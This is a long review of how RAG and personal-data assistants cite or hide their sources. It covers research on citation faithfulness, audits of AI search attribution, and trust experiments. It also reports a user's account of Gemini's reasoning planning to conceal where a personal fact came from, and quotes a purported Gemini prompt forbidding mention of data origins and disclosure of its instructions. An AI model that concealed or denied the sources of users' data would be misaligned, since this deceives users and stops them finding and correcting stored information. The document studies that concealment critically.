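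Buchmann and Gurevych also compared how well models cite when they can answer a question without documents and when they can't. They expected prior knowledge to make models cite worse. It clearly improved citations on MuSiQue, and on the other two datasets they could test, the effect varied by model. A model that already knows an answer can therefore still point a reader to the evidence.

### What an unfaithful citation is worth

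Two studies disagree about whether a model should cite a document that confirms an answer the model learned in training. Wallat and colleagues would have the model omit the citation or cite its own memory. Buchmann and Gurevych require the citation, because without it the reader has nothing to check.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes *corroborative* attributions, which identify sources that support a statement, from *contributive* attributions, which identify sources that caused the model to produce it. The paper deflines the second term with training data in mind, and *ContextCite* (2024) applies it to the documents in a prompt. Many uses need only one kind of attribution, and the harm from instructing a model not to mention its sources depends on which kind.

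The customer with the boots needs a way to confirm the answer. Suppose the assistant writes "You have 30 days (B)", but the generator took "30 days" from other shops' terms and attached policy B afterwards. The citation is unfaithful but still useful, because the customer can open policy B, find the 30-day limit and the date June 2025, and then rely on the shop's policy instead of the assistant. If the shop forbids citations, the customer loses this way to check the answer, no matter how poorly the citation reflected how the generator produced it.

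The shop's developer may need to know whether an answer came from a retrieved document or from training. Suppose the assistant says refunds take five working days and cites policy B, and the shop plans to change this to ten. Updating policy B will fix the answer if the generator took the figure from it, but if the figure came from training, the assistant may keep answering five. The citation doesn't show where the figure came from, so the developer has to change it in a test copy of the policy and ask again. A ban on citations would therefore make little difference to the developer here, and there is a good case that self-reported sources are too unreliable to be missed.

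Even so, the same unreliable citation could help a customer after the change. If the assistant still writes "five working days (B)", a customer who opens policy B will see "ten". Without the citation, the customer has no reason to doubt the answer until the money is late.

*ContextCite* makes the general point that finding what caused a statement can help when no source supports it. If the generator misreads policy B and writes "You can return sale goods for money", a search for a supporting document may find nothing, because neither policy supports the statement. Identifying the sentence about sale goods in policy B would show the developer what the generator misread. The usual measures would count a citation to policy B as incorrect, but a customer who followed it would find the rule that corrects the answer.

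The argument that suppression loses little therefore holds for tracing causes, and even there it can be overstated. When Khan and Bhuyan swapped in a passage from another question without planting any words, models cited it in only 17 of 7,625 cases. Citations carry information about which documents were relevant, but they are weakest at distinguishing documents that contain the same words. For example, both of the shop's policies promise a full refund for unworn goods, so a citation on that promise would reveal little about which policy the generator used. Nobody has measured what share of ordinary citations are faithful, so the amount of information about origin that a ban destroys is unknown.

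The argument for keeping citations depends on the citations being correct. CiteControl's results are encouraging for simple questions, but its one-document sets don't include conflicting versions of a rule, as the shop's policies do. A shop with old policies in its collection would have to test its own assistant on them.

If the citations prove correct, the shop can also label them without overstating what they show. Unlike "Source: June 2025 returns policy", the label "You can check this in our June 2025 returns policy" is accurate even if the generator didn't use the policy, and it sounds at least as natural to a customer.

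## Case reports of assistants told not to mention personal data

Some assistants are RAG systems that search the user's own past chats, emails and photos. A suppression instruction here hides how the assistant knows something about the user. The evidence on these instructions consists of a few users' reports, a prompt that one user posted, and the companies' descriptions of their products. Nobody has run a controlled experiment on them.

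*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how Personal Intelligence, a feature of Google's assistant Gemini, retrieves personal data from services such as Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. A user's emails and photos can far exceed the million tokens the model can read at once, so the system selects and combines the pieces that seem relevant to the question. If a user wants restaurants near the hotel on their next trip, the model searches recent emails for the booking and older ones for restaurants the user has liked. When it writes the answer, a detail such as "likes Thai food" may be a summary of many emails, with no single source to name.

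Developers may want an assistant not to mention personal data for reasons of both tone and privacy. In a thread from Hacker News, a forum for programmers, copied on frontpage, one commenter imagined a question about dog food that got the reply "according to your `user_context`, you have a husky", and thought this would feel impersonal. Another said most people would find it unsettling because it reminds them that the assistant keeps a record of them. Others pointed out that someone else might be looking at the screen, or that the user might paste the answer into an email. These are plausible opinions rather than measurements.

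Users may need attribution for personal data to find out what the assistant has stored and to correct or delete it, rather than to verify facts they already know, such as whether they own a husky. Google tells users who want Gemini to forget something from a connected app to delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app, because the information may remain in either place. A user who doesn't know where the information came from can't tell which chats and which app to check.

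### The Alembic conversation

In late 2025, a developer who posts as JakaJancar published an account titled *I caught Google Gemini using my data and then covering it up*. Gemini had mentioned the developer's past use of Alembic, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure, and the developer asked about it. The reasoning that Gemini displayed, which is text the model generates before its reply, included the line "I cannot divulge the source of my knowledge or confirm/deny its existence", followed by a plan to "acknowledge only the information from the current conversation".

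Commenters on frontpage's copy of the thread quoted those lines and may have shortened them. The copy is from 7 February 2026 and lists the discussion as two months old, so the post probably appeared in November or December 2025. The commenters quoted the reasoning but not the reply. One called the reply apologetic and another called it a lie, so it is unclear whether Gemini denied having a source or only avoided naming it.

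Google had announced months earlier that Gemini would use past chats. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025) dates the launch to 13 August. According to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, the setting was on by default and would make Gemini feel like a partner "who's already up to speed". The developer seems to have learned about the feature only from this conversation. In the discussion, the developer denied accusing Google of a cover-up but said that "Gemini in this specific conversation clearly was" covering something up. A company can publicly describe a feature while its assistant conceals its use in a particular answer.

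9to5Google (2025) reported in February that, according to Google, Gemini's responses may indicate when they use past chats. Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* describes a "Previous chats" label that appears below such responses and can occasionally be wrong. If the label was there, the developer could have learned from it what the reply left out, but nobody in the discussion mentioned seeing one.

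### A vague rule, a fault or misleading reasoning

Gemini may have applied a reasonable rule about tone too broadly. One commenter suggested that the rule was something like "never mention user_context unless the user brings it up", where `user_context` is the internal name for the stored facts. The developer asked about Alembic without using the term `user_context`, so the rule, read literally, would still apply. Models in the LlamaIndex and OpenAI forum threads had misapplied "do not mention" instructions in similar ways.

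A second user in the discussion posted fragments of what they believed was their own `user_context`. The fragments included excerpts from recent chats, with an instruction not to quote them, summarise them or use them to justify a response. They allowed Gemini to draw on a separate list of facts if the user requested background or mentioned `user_context`. This closely matches the suggested rule, but the two comments appeared in the same thread, so one may have inspired the other. The second user was fairly confident that the fragments were real, but couldn't reproduce them a few hours later and couldn't rule out that the model had invented parts.

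Several commenters thought the conversation looked like a bug. One guessed that Gemini receives the stored facts even when a user has turned memory off, along with an instruction not to use them. Another replied that nothing suggested the developer had turned memory off. Another guess was that the app discards the model's earlier reasoning, so when asked, the model had no record of why it had mentioned Alembic. This could explain a confused reply, but it fits poorly with the model's reasoning about a source it must not reveal.

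The displayed reasoning may also be a poor guide to what happened. The model generates it the same way it generates the answer, and it can contain plain falsehoods. When one commenter asked about a rabbit on their lawn, the model's reasoning described the animal as a visitor to "my lawn". Another commenter thought the developer's question made the assistant look as if it had something to hide, and the model continued the scene. On that view, Gemini could have written about forbidden knowledge without having any rule against revealing it.

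An over-applied rule seems the most likely of these explanations, since developers do write such rules and models do misapply them. A suspicious question could also have contributed. Establishing the cause would require the prompt that Gemini received in that conversation, which Google hasn't published.

### What one conversation can prove

If the developer's record is accurate, Gemini can generate reasoning about hiding the source of a personal fact. Like the forum threads, the record doesn't show how often this happens, because users rarely post about honest answers.

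Even recognising a false denial can be difficult, because the reply alone doesn't reveal what was in the context. In *Just how much does AI know about you?*, Lieberman (2026) asked Gemini to show everything it knew about the author. Gemini replied that it had no "file" and no access to private documents or emails unless the user shared them in that conversation. This could have been true if personalisation was switched off. The post is from 4 March 2026, a week after *Gemini app rolling out 'Past Chats' personalization to free users* (9to5Google, 2026) reported that the feature was starting to reach free accounts, so two people with similar accounts might have had different settings.

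A user could get better evidence without seeing the prompt. They could mention an unusual but harmless fact in one chat, ask related questions in many new chats, and follow up with "How did you know that?" whenever the fact appeared. Asking the same questions with past chats turned off would show how often the model guesses the fact by chance. Fifty follow-up questions would be enough to detect a common problem but not to rule out a rare one, because even if none of the 50 replies were a denial, the true rate could still be nearly 6 percent. To find out whether an instruction causes the denials, Google would have to remove it and repeat the test.

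### Leaving a source unsaid and denying it

Suppose the boot shop's assistant can search a customer's past chats. In April the customer mentioned having wide feet, and in October the assistant recommends a wide fitting without explaining why. The customer asks, "How did you know I have wide feet?" The replies below are invented.

| Reply | What the customer learns |
|---|---|
| "You mentioned it when we chatted in April." | Where the fact came from, and so which chat to correct or delete. |
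| "I can't tell you where I got that." | That the shop has a record, though not where. The customer can ask the shop. |
| "I didn't know. It's just our most popular fitting." | Something false. The customer has no reason to look for a record. |

In October, the assistant did not mention its source. That is often harmless, and a good shop assistant would similarly remember a customer's wide feet without explaining how. But a good shop assistant would also answer if the customer asked. The second reply openly withholds the source, while the third deceives a customer who is trying to find out.

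A developer who tells a model never to mention its context usually just wants the model not to bring it up. But taken literally, the instruction also applies when a user asks about the context directly, so a model that obeys it has to refuse, change the subject or make something up. LlamaIndex's default prompt has the same problem because it makes no exceptions. The risk is greater with personal data because users are more likely to ask how an assistant knows about them than how it knows about refunds.

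The exception should cover ordinary questions and not depend on a technical term such as `user_context`. It also has to allow for cases in which the generator can't identify the source. One possible wording, which a developer would need to test, is:

> You don't need to announce where you learned something about the user. If the user asks how you know it, however they phrase it, name the source. If you can't tell which source it came from, say so. Never pass off stored information as a guess, and never deny having it.

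This would let the assistant recommend the wide fitting without comment in October. If its context contained only a summary such as "has wide feet", it could reply that the fact was in the customer's stored information but that it couldn't tell which chat the fact came from. The customer would then at least know there was something to look for.

### The Gemini prompt that a user posted

*Gemini System Prompt* (mkaramuk, 2026), posted on 21 May 2026, is a long set of instructions that appear to come from Gemini. Searches found no confirmation from Google that the text is genuine, and it could be incomplete, altered or partly invented. If the text is genuine, it is direct evidence that Google asked Gemini to hide where personal facts came from, at least in some conversations. It does not show how well Gemini complied.

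According to the text, Gemini should use personal data only when it is relevant to the question and improves the answer. It should apply the data without citing it, to "mimic natural human familiarity, where context is understood, not announced". The prompt bans openings such as "Based on ...", "Since you ..." and "You've mentioned ...". It also forbids referring to the data's origin "UNLESS the user explicitly asks and/or the data is Sensitive". Sensitive data includes health, religion, immigration status and financial records, and Gemini should leave it out of its answers unless the user explicitly requests it.

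The exception for direct questions improves on a blanket ban, because a model that follows it stays silent but doesn't deny anything. However, "and/or" makes the exception ambiguous. If either condition is enough, Gemini may explain where it learned about Alembic when the user asks. If both are necessary, it may not, because experience with a database tool isn't sensitive. The first reading is surely intended, but a model might not always follow it. "Explicitly" adds to the uncertainty, since a user who asks "Why did you bring up Alembic?" is asking for a reason and only implies a question about the source.

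Another rule in the prompt, which forbids Gemini to reveal or discuss its instructions under any circumstances, could interfere with the exception. A user who asks "Do you use my emails without telling me?" is asking about the data and, indirectly, about the instructions. Gemini could honestly answer the question about the data and decline to discuss the instructions, but a model that treats the whole question as forbidden might evade it, with reasoning much like that in the Alembic conversation. However, the posted prompt is about six months newer than that conversation, so we can't tell from it what rules Gemini had then.

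The prompt ends with a checklist of four serious errors for Gemini to look for before it replies. One is using phrases such as "Based on...", and Gemini must rewrite any reply that contains them. The checklist doesn't include failing to answer a question about where data came from. If it has any effect, Gemini will check for stock phrases more reliably than for honesty about its sources.

Banning "Since you ..." removes more information than banning "Based on the context provided", because "Since you ..." normally introduces the fact that the assistant relied on, and that fact may be wrong. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), the product's January 2026 announcement, explains that Gemini might see hundreds of photos taken at a golf course and conclude that a parent loves golf, when they go because their son plays. Venkatachary mentions similar mistakes, such as suggesting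 an anniversary dinner with a former partner or assuming that someone likes heavy metal because they bought concert tickets for their brother.

Google suggests that users correct Gemini, for example by writing "I don't like golf". That is easy if the answer begins "Since you love golf, you could stay near the course." If Gemini recommends the same hotel without giving a reason, the parent may only think it's a poor suggestion. The posted prompt tells Gemini to stick to known facts and not to speculate about what they imply, which should prevent some of these mistakes. But it also tells Gemini to apply users' corrections "silently", so a parent wouldn't see whether Gemini had applied the correction properly.

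### Google's promise to explain

In January, however, Woodward, a Google vice president, had promised that users wouldn't have to guess where an answer came from, because "Gemini will try to reference or explain the information it used" from connected sources. If it didn't, they could ask. Google's product page *Personal Intelligence* still contained almost the same promise in July 2026, two months after the prompt appeared.

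Under the promise, Gemini tries to give the source without being asked, and users can ask if it doesn't, whereas under the posted prompt it gives the source only when users ask or the data is sensitive. In Woodward's own example, Gemini suggested all-weather tyres and referred to the family's road trips to Oklahoma, which it had found in Google Photos. The posted prompt would allow the suggestion but not an opening like "Since you drive to Oklahoma".

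Google could keep the promise without changing the answer's wording. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that small icons for Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search appear beside personalised text in Gemini and in AI Mode, the chat version of Google Search. Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, documented them in AI Mode on 28 January 2026 and found that tapping one led to the information or photos used for the answer. If the icons work reliably, the prompt's ban mostly affects style, though an icon that only identified Gmail as the source would be much less useful than a link to the email.

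The labels for other kinds of personal data have weaker guarantees. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, users will "usually" find a label below the response if Gemini used facts they had asked it to save, but the label may appear incorrectly. The January promise mentions only connected sources, so it may not cover past chats, the probable source in the Alembic case. Google has also told users that the model's thinking summary can show when it used personal context. The Alembic developer learned something from such a display, though its text may not have accurately described what the model did.

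Users can also test an answer themselves by choosing "Try without personalization", which, according to Google, has Gemini write it again without their data. If the golf hotel disappears, personal data probably influenced the first answer. The test is rough because a model's answers vary anyway, and one comparison doesn't identify the photo or email responsible. Turning personalisation off in the middle of a chat is a weaker test because Gemini can still use what it wrote earlier in that chat.

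### ChatGPT's memory sources

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (5 May 2026) introduced "memory sources", a list that shows the user what context ChatGPT used to personalise a response. OpenAI also lets the answers mention personal facts openly. In the announcement's sample conversation, a user asks for a new place to drink tea, and the answer opens with "Since you already hit Asha Tea House pretty often", which the posted Gemini prompt would forbid. The user can see the assumption in the answer and look for its origin in the list.

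Mentioning a remembered fact helps the user notice when it is out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced a memory update in June 2026, describes a user back home from Singapore who asks for takeaway food that is still open. With an outdated memory, ChatGPT replies that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends restaurants there. The user can see at once that ChatGPT has the wrong location. An outdated memory of the user's budget or diet would be harder to spot if the answer didn't mention it.

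OpenAI warned in May that memory sources "may not show every factor that shaped an answer". For example, ChatGPT might search and refer to many past chats but list only the most relevant. A user can therefore tell from the list that ChatGPT used a certain chat, but not that it ignored an unlisted one. Even after the user deletes every listed chat, ChatGPT may still bring up the fact.

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* says the list can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails. The list doesn't appear when the user shares a conversation through a link. This protects the user's privacy, but a friend who receives the tea recommendations may not realise how far they reflect someone else's tastes. The answer's opening about Asha Tea House, if it was kept, gives the friend a clue.

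ChatGPT users can also give this kind of instruction themselves. In the summary of what ChatGPT remembers, they can select "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to a fact without deleting its source. OpenAI says on its help page that this changes how ChatGPT personalises its answers, but doesn't say whether a fact can still influence an answer that doesn't mention it. The option may be enough for someone who wants to avoid reminders of a former partner. A user whose summary contains a mistake needs ChatGPT to stop relying on it, so it is safer to correct the entry or delete it along with the chat, file or email it came from.

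## Audits of AI search and studies of how readers use citations

A customer using a shop's AI assistant doesn't see its prompt, so they can't tell whether a citation is missing because an instruction suppressed it or because the model just didn't write one. Experiments that show people the same answer with and without citations are therefore fairly close evidence of how such an instruction affects readers, although none of them used one. Audits of AI search are less direct evidence because they count missing citations without identifying the cause.

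### Pages that AI search reads but doesn't credit

Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined 13,929 answers from LMArena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The answers date from March and April 2025. They came from 11 models with web search, all versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini or Perplexity's Sonar. For each answer, the researchers calculated:

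attribution gap = distinct pages in the model's search log − distinct pages cited in the answer

They counted a citation only if its page appeared in the log, which excluded invented references.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini | Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 5,272 | 2,394 | 6,263 |
| Median pages in the log | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Median pages cited | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Answers with no pages in the log | 24% | 34% | 2% |
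| Answers with no citations | 25% | 92% | 11% |
| Answers with pages in the log but no citations | 1% | 58% | 9% |

The last row follows from the two above it, since an answer with an empty log can't have a citation that counts. It covers the 14 percent of the whole sample in which the system searched but the reader can't see what it found. These answers look most like the product of a suppression instruction. Strauss and colleagues also criticise answers written without a search for relying on what the model learned from publishers in training, but those answers have no retrieved page to credit.

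For a typical question about current affairs, the researchers estimate that Gemini and Sonar each left about three pages uncredited, compared with 0.18 for GPT-4o. They don't believe the GPT-4o figure, because OpenAI's logs seem to list little beyond the pages that the answer cites, and 7 percent of GPT-4o's citations led to pages missing from the log. In limited tests, OpenAI's search interface also showed far more page visits than the logs did.

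### Why an audit can't identify a suppression instruction

In most of Gemini's answers, the audit found many pages in the log but no links in the text. An instruction not to cite would produce this pattern, but so would several other causes. The model may have had no instruction to cite and no tendency to cite without one. It may have answered from parametric knowledge because the pages were not useful. If five pages contained the same fact, it may have cited only one. The audit counts every page in the log as relevant and used, but the log only shows which pages the system fetched.

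Sources may also have appeared outside the text that Strauss and colleagues examined. They counted links and numbered references in the text that each company's API returned, so their count would not include a list of sources shown beside the answer in a consumer app.

Citations may also be missing because a platform's operators turned them off. In a side test reported in *Search Arena* (2025), Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, who operate LMArena's search section, switched off inline citations for a Gemini model so that the citations wouldn't sway votes. They could have done this with an instruction or by deleting the markers, and users would have seen the same thing either way. As with the Alembic conversation, only those who run the system could establish the cause.

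Strauss and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same question and estimated how many extra citations a model produced for each extra page it opened. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.45 and varied almost eight times more within companies than between them, which the researchers take as a sign that design choices matter more than the provider. Differences between one company's models might also be a clue to whether it bans mentioning sources, since a company-wide ban should affect them all.

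However, this measure can mislead. Suppose one model never cites and another cites half the pages it opens. If the second model opens ten fewer pages, it produces five fewer citations. The citation gap between the two models shrinks by five, so the first model scores half a citation per page. This could explain why a Gemini model scored about 0.43, among the best, although 92 percent of Gemini's answers cited nothing.

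### How often visible citations mislead

Searches found no later audit that counts uncredited pages, but a large one from May 2026 examined the quality of the citations that readers see. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 communities on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange to each of ten search-enabled models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. Their system prompt set no rules for citing, and only 7.2 percent of the 112,000 answers had no citations. The models and questions differ from those in the 2025 audit, so the lower figure isn't evidence that providers have improved.

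The resulting dataset, CiteTrace, has 761,495 citations whose pages the researchers could retrieve and evaluate. GPT-4o mini scored each citation from 1 to 5 on three tests, and scores of 1 or 2 counted as failures. "Fidelity" here means roughly the same as citation correctness.

| Test | Example of a failure | Citations that failed | Variation between models that the provider accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
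| Fidelity | The cited page doesn't contain the claim | 30.6% | 88% |
| Suitability | A personal blog for a medical question | 27.1% | 96% |
| Alignment | A promotional page for a factual question | 5.1% | 96% |

Different citations tended to fail different tests. Based on the overlaps that Seo and colleagues report, about 53 percent of citations failed at least one test. The share of answers with at least one failed citation ranged from 71.3 percent for Claude Haiku to 96.1 percent for a reasoning version of xAI's Grok. This share depends partly on how many citations a model gives, because an answer with nine citations has more chances to include a bad one than an answer with five.

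No model did well on both fidelity and suitability. GPT-5 mostly chose suitable sources, with a failure rate of 8.0 percent, but 42.3 percent of its citations failed on fidelity. Claude Haiku did better on fidelity, with a failure rate of 12.3 percent, but worse on suitability, at 30.1 percent.

An answer can be right even when its citation fails. When the researchers asked about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs that failed the fidelity test 80 to 100 percent of the time. Readers could tell these answers apart only by opening the links. Banning citations would have removed both the good and the misleading links without changing the wording of any claim.

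Seo and colleagues attribute the differences between providers mainly to their search systems. Two models from the same provider usually drew on similar kinds of sources, even when one was larger. The generator had more influence on fidelity, where Perplexity's reasoning model failed 18.0 percent of the time and its other model 34.1 percent. But providers also write hidden instructions and process the finished text, and the audit can't separate the effects of these steps from those of the search system. The percentages in the last column also describe differences between models, so a reader can't tell from the provider alone whether a particular citation is sound.

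Seo and colleagues could retrieve only 58 percent of the cited addresses. Forums were the hardest to retrieve, and because forums are often unsuitable sources, the researchers regard their reported failure rates as conservative. GPT-4o mini's scores agreed well with human judges' scores on samples of 200.

The suitability results hardly apply to a shop whose assistant searches only the shop's own policies, since every document there is official. The shop's nearest equivalent to an unsuitable source is an outdated policy, and CiteTrace has no test designed to catch that.

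### Citations raise trust, even when they are wrong

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Their website showed each ChatGPT answer with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. It found the citations by searching Google for the finished answer, so they did not affect the wording. Some participants instead saw links from other people's questions.

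Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but making them random reduced that gain by 0.27, to about 0.13. When people had checked the random links, their trust did not differ significantly from trust in answers without citations. The paper makes no other direct comparison between random citations and none, although its abstract says the increase held even for random citations. The analysis also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all these effects look more certain than they are.

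A much larger experiment supports the claim more strongly. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, a preregistered study, Li and Aral (2025) showed text from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. The text answered nine queries, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. Adding reference links raised people's trust in the answer and their willingness to share it, and the gain was about the same when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect on trust was significant for only three of the nine queries. It was larger among people without a college degree.

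The two studies had different results on whether bad links reduce trust in an answer. In Ding and colleagues' study, the average loss of 0.27 probably didn't arise because participants noticed the irrelevant addresses. The addresses appeared when participants moved the mouse over a citation, which they did for fewer than a tenth of the cited answers. Those answers would have needed ratings almost three points lower to produce the loss, but their average rating was 7.55. Chance differences between the groups may explain part of the loss.

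Source icons had much less effect in *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw source icons, some a confidence rating, and some neither. Participants who saw either indicator often rated accuracy, trust and overall impression no differently from those who saw neither. Participants couldn't open the sources in the screenshot.

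Participants in that experiment were also poor at judging an answer's accuracy from its text. On a five-point accuracy scale, they rated correct answers 3.78 on average and incorrect ones 3.63. The incorrect answers included a drug dose five times too high and advice to water a snake plant every day.

If citations raise trust equally in right and wrong answers, they don't help readers tell the two apart. Removing them doesn't help either, since it lowers trust in both. A shop that forbids citations would probably make customers slightly more cautious about every answer, but it would also take away their way to check which ones deserve caution.

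Citations can also help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. In a large preregistered experiment summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people relied less on wrong answers when they had source citations, whereas explanations alone made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people used an interface that showed the evidence for each claim in answers about research papers. They trusted the model less than with the ordinary interface, but the researchers detected no difference in how much they relied on it.

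### Few readers open the links

People rarely click on the sources cited in Google's AI Overviews. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025, including 91,121 visits to Google's results pages. About 18 percent of searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a source cited in it in about 1 percent of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of those visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no overview.

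The true rate for cited sources could be somewhat higher, because the researchers matched clicks against only the first three links in each overview and collected the overviews in April, after the searches took place. Many searches also need no checking, because a wrong answer would do the user no harm.

Participants in experiments check more often, perhaps because they know researchers are watching. In Ding and colleagues' study, people moved the mouse over a citation in 9.8 percent of cited answers, and 42 percent of participants did so at least once. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine assistants. For every assistant, the students hovered over or clicked on references less than 25 percent of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22 percent for hovering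 and 12 percent for clicking. The students' average satisfaction was still above 4 out of 5 for most assistants.

People say they are more careful than this. In a survey of 1,000 US users by Warren and colleagues, about 95 percent said they verified AI answers at least some of the time, and reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods. This is consistent with the browsing data, since someone who opens one source a month can truthfully say they verify answers some of the time.

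Users can also check an answer by questioning the assistant. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7 percent of them, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. Both kinds of reply were generally more common after answers that used attribution language, such as a reference to research or experts, although the data can't show that the language caused them. A suppression instruction that makes no exception for direct questions can block this kind of checking too.

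The same study found attribution language in 31.9 percent of the answers but a web address in only 1.33 percent, so many answers refer to a source that the user can't open. The true gap is probably smaller, because the saved conversations don't preserve every source that users saw, and the researchers detected attribution language by matching word patterns. Banning vague appeals to experts, unlike banning links, might keep users from trusting some answers too much.

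Suppose the shop's assistant tells 1,000 customers they have 60 days to return their boots, each time with a link to the outdated policy A. If customers clicked as rarely as Google's users did, about ten would open the policy and could notice its date. The link could help the other 990 only indirectly, for example if a single complaint led the shop to remove policy A from its collection. However, customers with money at stake may click more often than people looking up a fact.

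Low click rates are a better reason to put important details in the answer itself than to leave sources out. The sentence "Under our March 2024 policy, you have 60 days" shows all 1,000 customers the date without a click, but a strict suppression instruction forbids it. None of these studies tested whether readers notice a date in the wording, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

### People tend to vote for answers with more citations

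Developers who remove citations to please users might expect people to prefer answers without them. The best available preference data suggest the opposite. Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on pairs of answers from models with web search between March and May 2025. They analysed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from the results of paired contests, and added the number of citations:

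log-odds that answer A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + *β* × (normalised difference in citations)

The estimated *β* was 0.209, so an advantage of one unit on the normalised scale would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50 to 55 percent. Answer length had a stronger association, at 0.334. Users also tended to vote against answers that cited Wikipedia, perhaps because its articles are too broad or too slow to cover recent events.

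The researchers had a language model check whether each page cited in about 800 conversations supported its claim. Votes were associated almost equally with the number of supporting citations (coefficient 0.285) and the number of irrelevant ones (0.273). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes. Voters seem to have rewarded the presence of citations without checking them, which fits the low click rates.

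These are correlations. A model that cites more may also have searched more thoroughly or written a better answer, and users of a site for comparing search models may care about sources more than a shop's customers do. The votes also concern the number of citations, so they don't show how people would react to an answer with none.

The side test without inline citations comes closer to the case of a model told not to mention its sources, because people saw answers based on web search with no sign of where they came from. Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without search in LMArena's general chat section. Users preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, with 245 ties, so there was no clear winner. In the search section, where citations were visible, models with search beat the same Gemini model without search by 126 votes to 90, with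 99 ties.

The citations may not explain the difference, because the two tests also involved different rivals and different questions, and people in the search section expected web results. The first test shows that many people accept an answer without citations when they don't expect any. On simple factual questions they even preferred the search version, although they couldn't see where its facts came from.

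### No direct evidence on naturalness

Searches found no study in which people rated how natural the same answer sounded with and without a phrase such as "According to the document". The claim that users find such phrases unnatural is based on developers' opinions and a few forum complaints. The claim may well be true of "Based on the context provided". The LMArena votes are consistent with it, because someone can like citation markers and still dislike a clumsy opening.

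The closest experiment is by Warren and colleagues. Some participants saw source icons with a sentence about the sources, such as "Plant experts agree on the best care for a snake plant". Others saw the icons alone, a confidence rating in a speech bubble, or no indicator. The icons with a sentence got the highest average rating for giving people enough information to judge the answer, 3.50 out of 5, but this was significantly better only than the confidence rating's 3.34. Overall impressions of the chatbot differed little between the versions. People evidently didn't dislike the wording much, but the researchers didn't ask whether it sounded natural.

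When planning the study, Warren and colleagues described wording such as "reliable sources agree" as a more natural, conversational way to convey confidence than a label or a percentage. This is also a designer's opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that mentioning sources makes an assistant sound artificial. Whether a mention sounds natural probably depends largely on the phrase. For example, a clerk might say "our policy changed in June" but would not say "based on the information provided".

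A direct test could show people one of three answers: "Based on the context provided, you have 30 days", "Under our June 2025 policy, you have 30 days" or "You have 30 days". All three versions would include a link to the policy. Participants would rate how natural the answer sounded and decide whether to rely on it. Some of the answers should come from an outdated policy, so that researchers could count how many people checked the policy and how many caught the mistake. If participants found the second version as natural as the third, a shop would have no reason to ban it because of its tone.

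## Tests of methods that record sources outside the answer's wording

A developer who bans source phrases because of their tone can still have the system store the sources in a separate record, which the shop can show to customers as links or keep for its staff. The tests below measure how accurate such records are. None of them used a suppression instruction, so a developer who combines a record with a ban would still have to check that the ban doesn't make the record less accurate.

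### Citations in a separate field

*Search results*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for Claude developers, describes structured citations, one format for such a record. The developer sends each retrieved passage's title, source (a web address or an internal identifier) and text, which is divided into pieces. Citations are off by default, and a developer who turns them on must do so for every passage in the request.

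Claude returns the answer in segments. Any segment that draws on a passage comes with a list of citations, and each citation contains the passage's title and source, the cited text and its position. For the boots question, one segment might look like this invented example:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Text | You have 30 days to return unworn goods, so the boots are past the limit. |
| Cited text | Customers may return unworn goods within 30 days for a full refund. |
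| Title | Returns policy, June 2025 |
| Source | returns-2025-06 |

The text is the same sentence the suppressing prompt was meant to produce. The shop's website could show the other fields as a link or in a panel that opens with a click, much as ChatGPT lists its memory sources. It could also hide them and save them for staff.

The format has no field for a document's date, so the shop should put the date in the title. The shop should also divide its policies into small pieces, because a citation covers whole pieces. If policy B were a single piece, a citation for the 30-day limit would also include the rules on postage and sale goods.

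Structured citations don't remove stock phrases. The answer in Anthropic's example begins "Here's what I found about Acme Dashboard", so a developer who dislikes such openings would still want an instruction about tone. That instruction could affect the citations. Anthropic says that Claude needs no special prompting to cite, but warns that requesting only JSON may produce few citations or none. A rule such as "never cite the context" might have a similar effect. It would be safer to ban only the phrases, then compare the number of citations with and without the ban.

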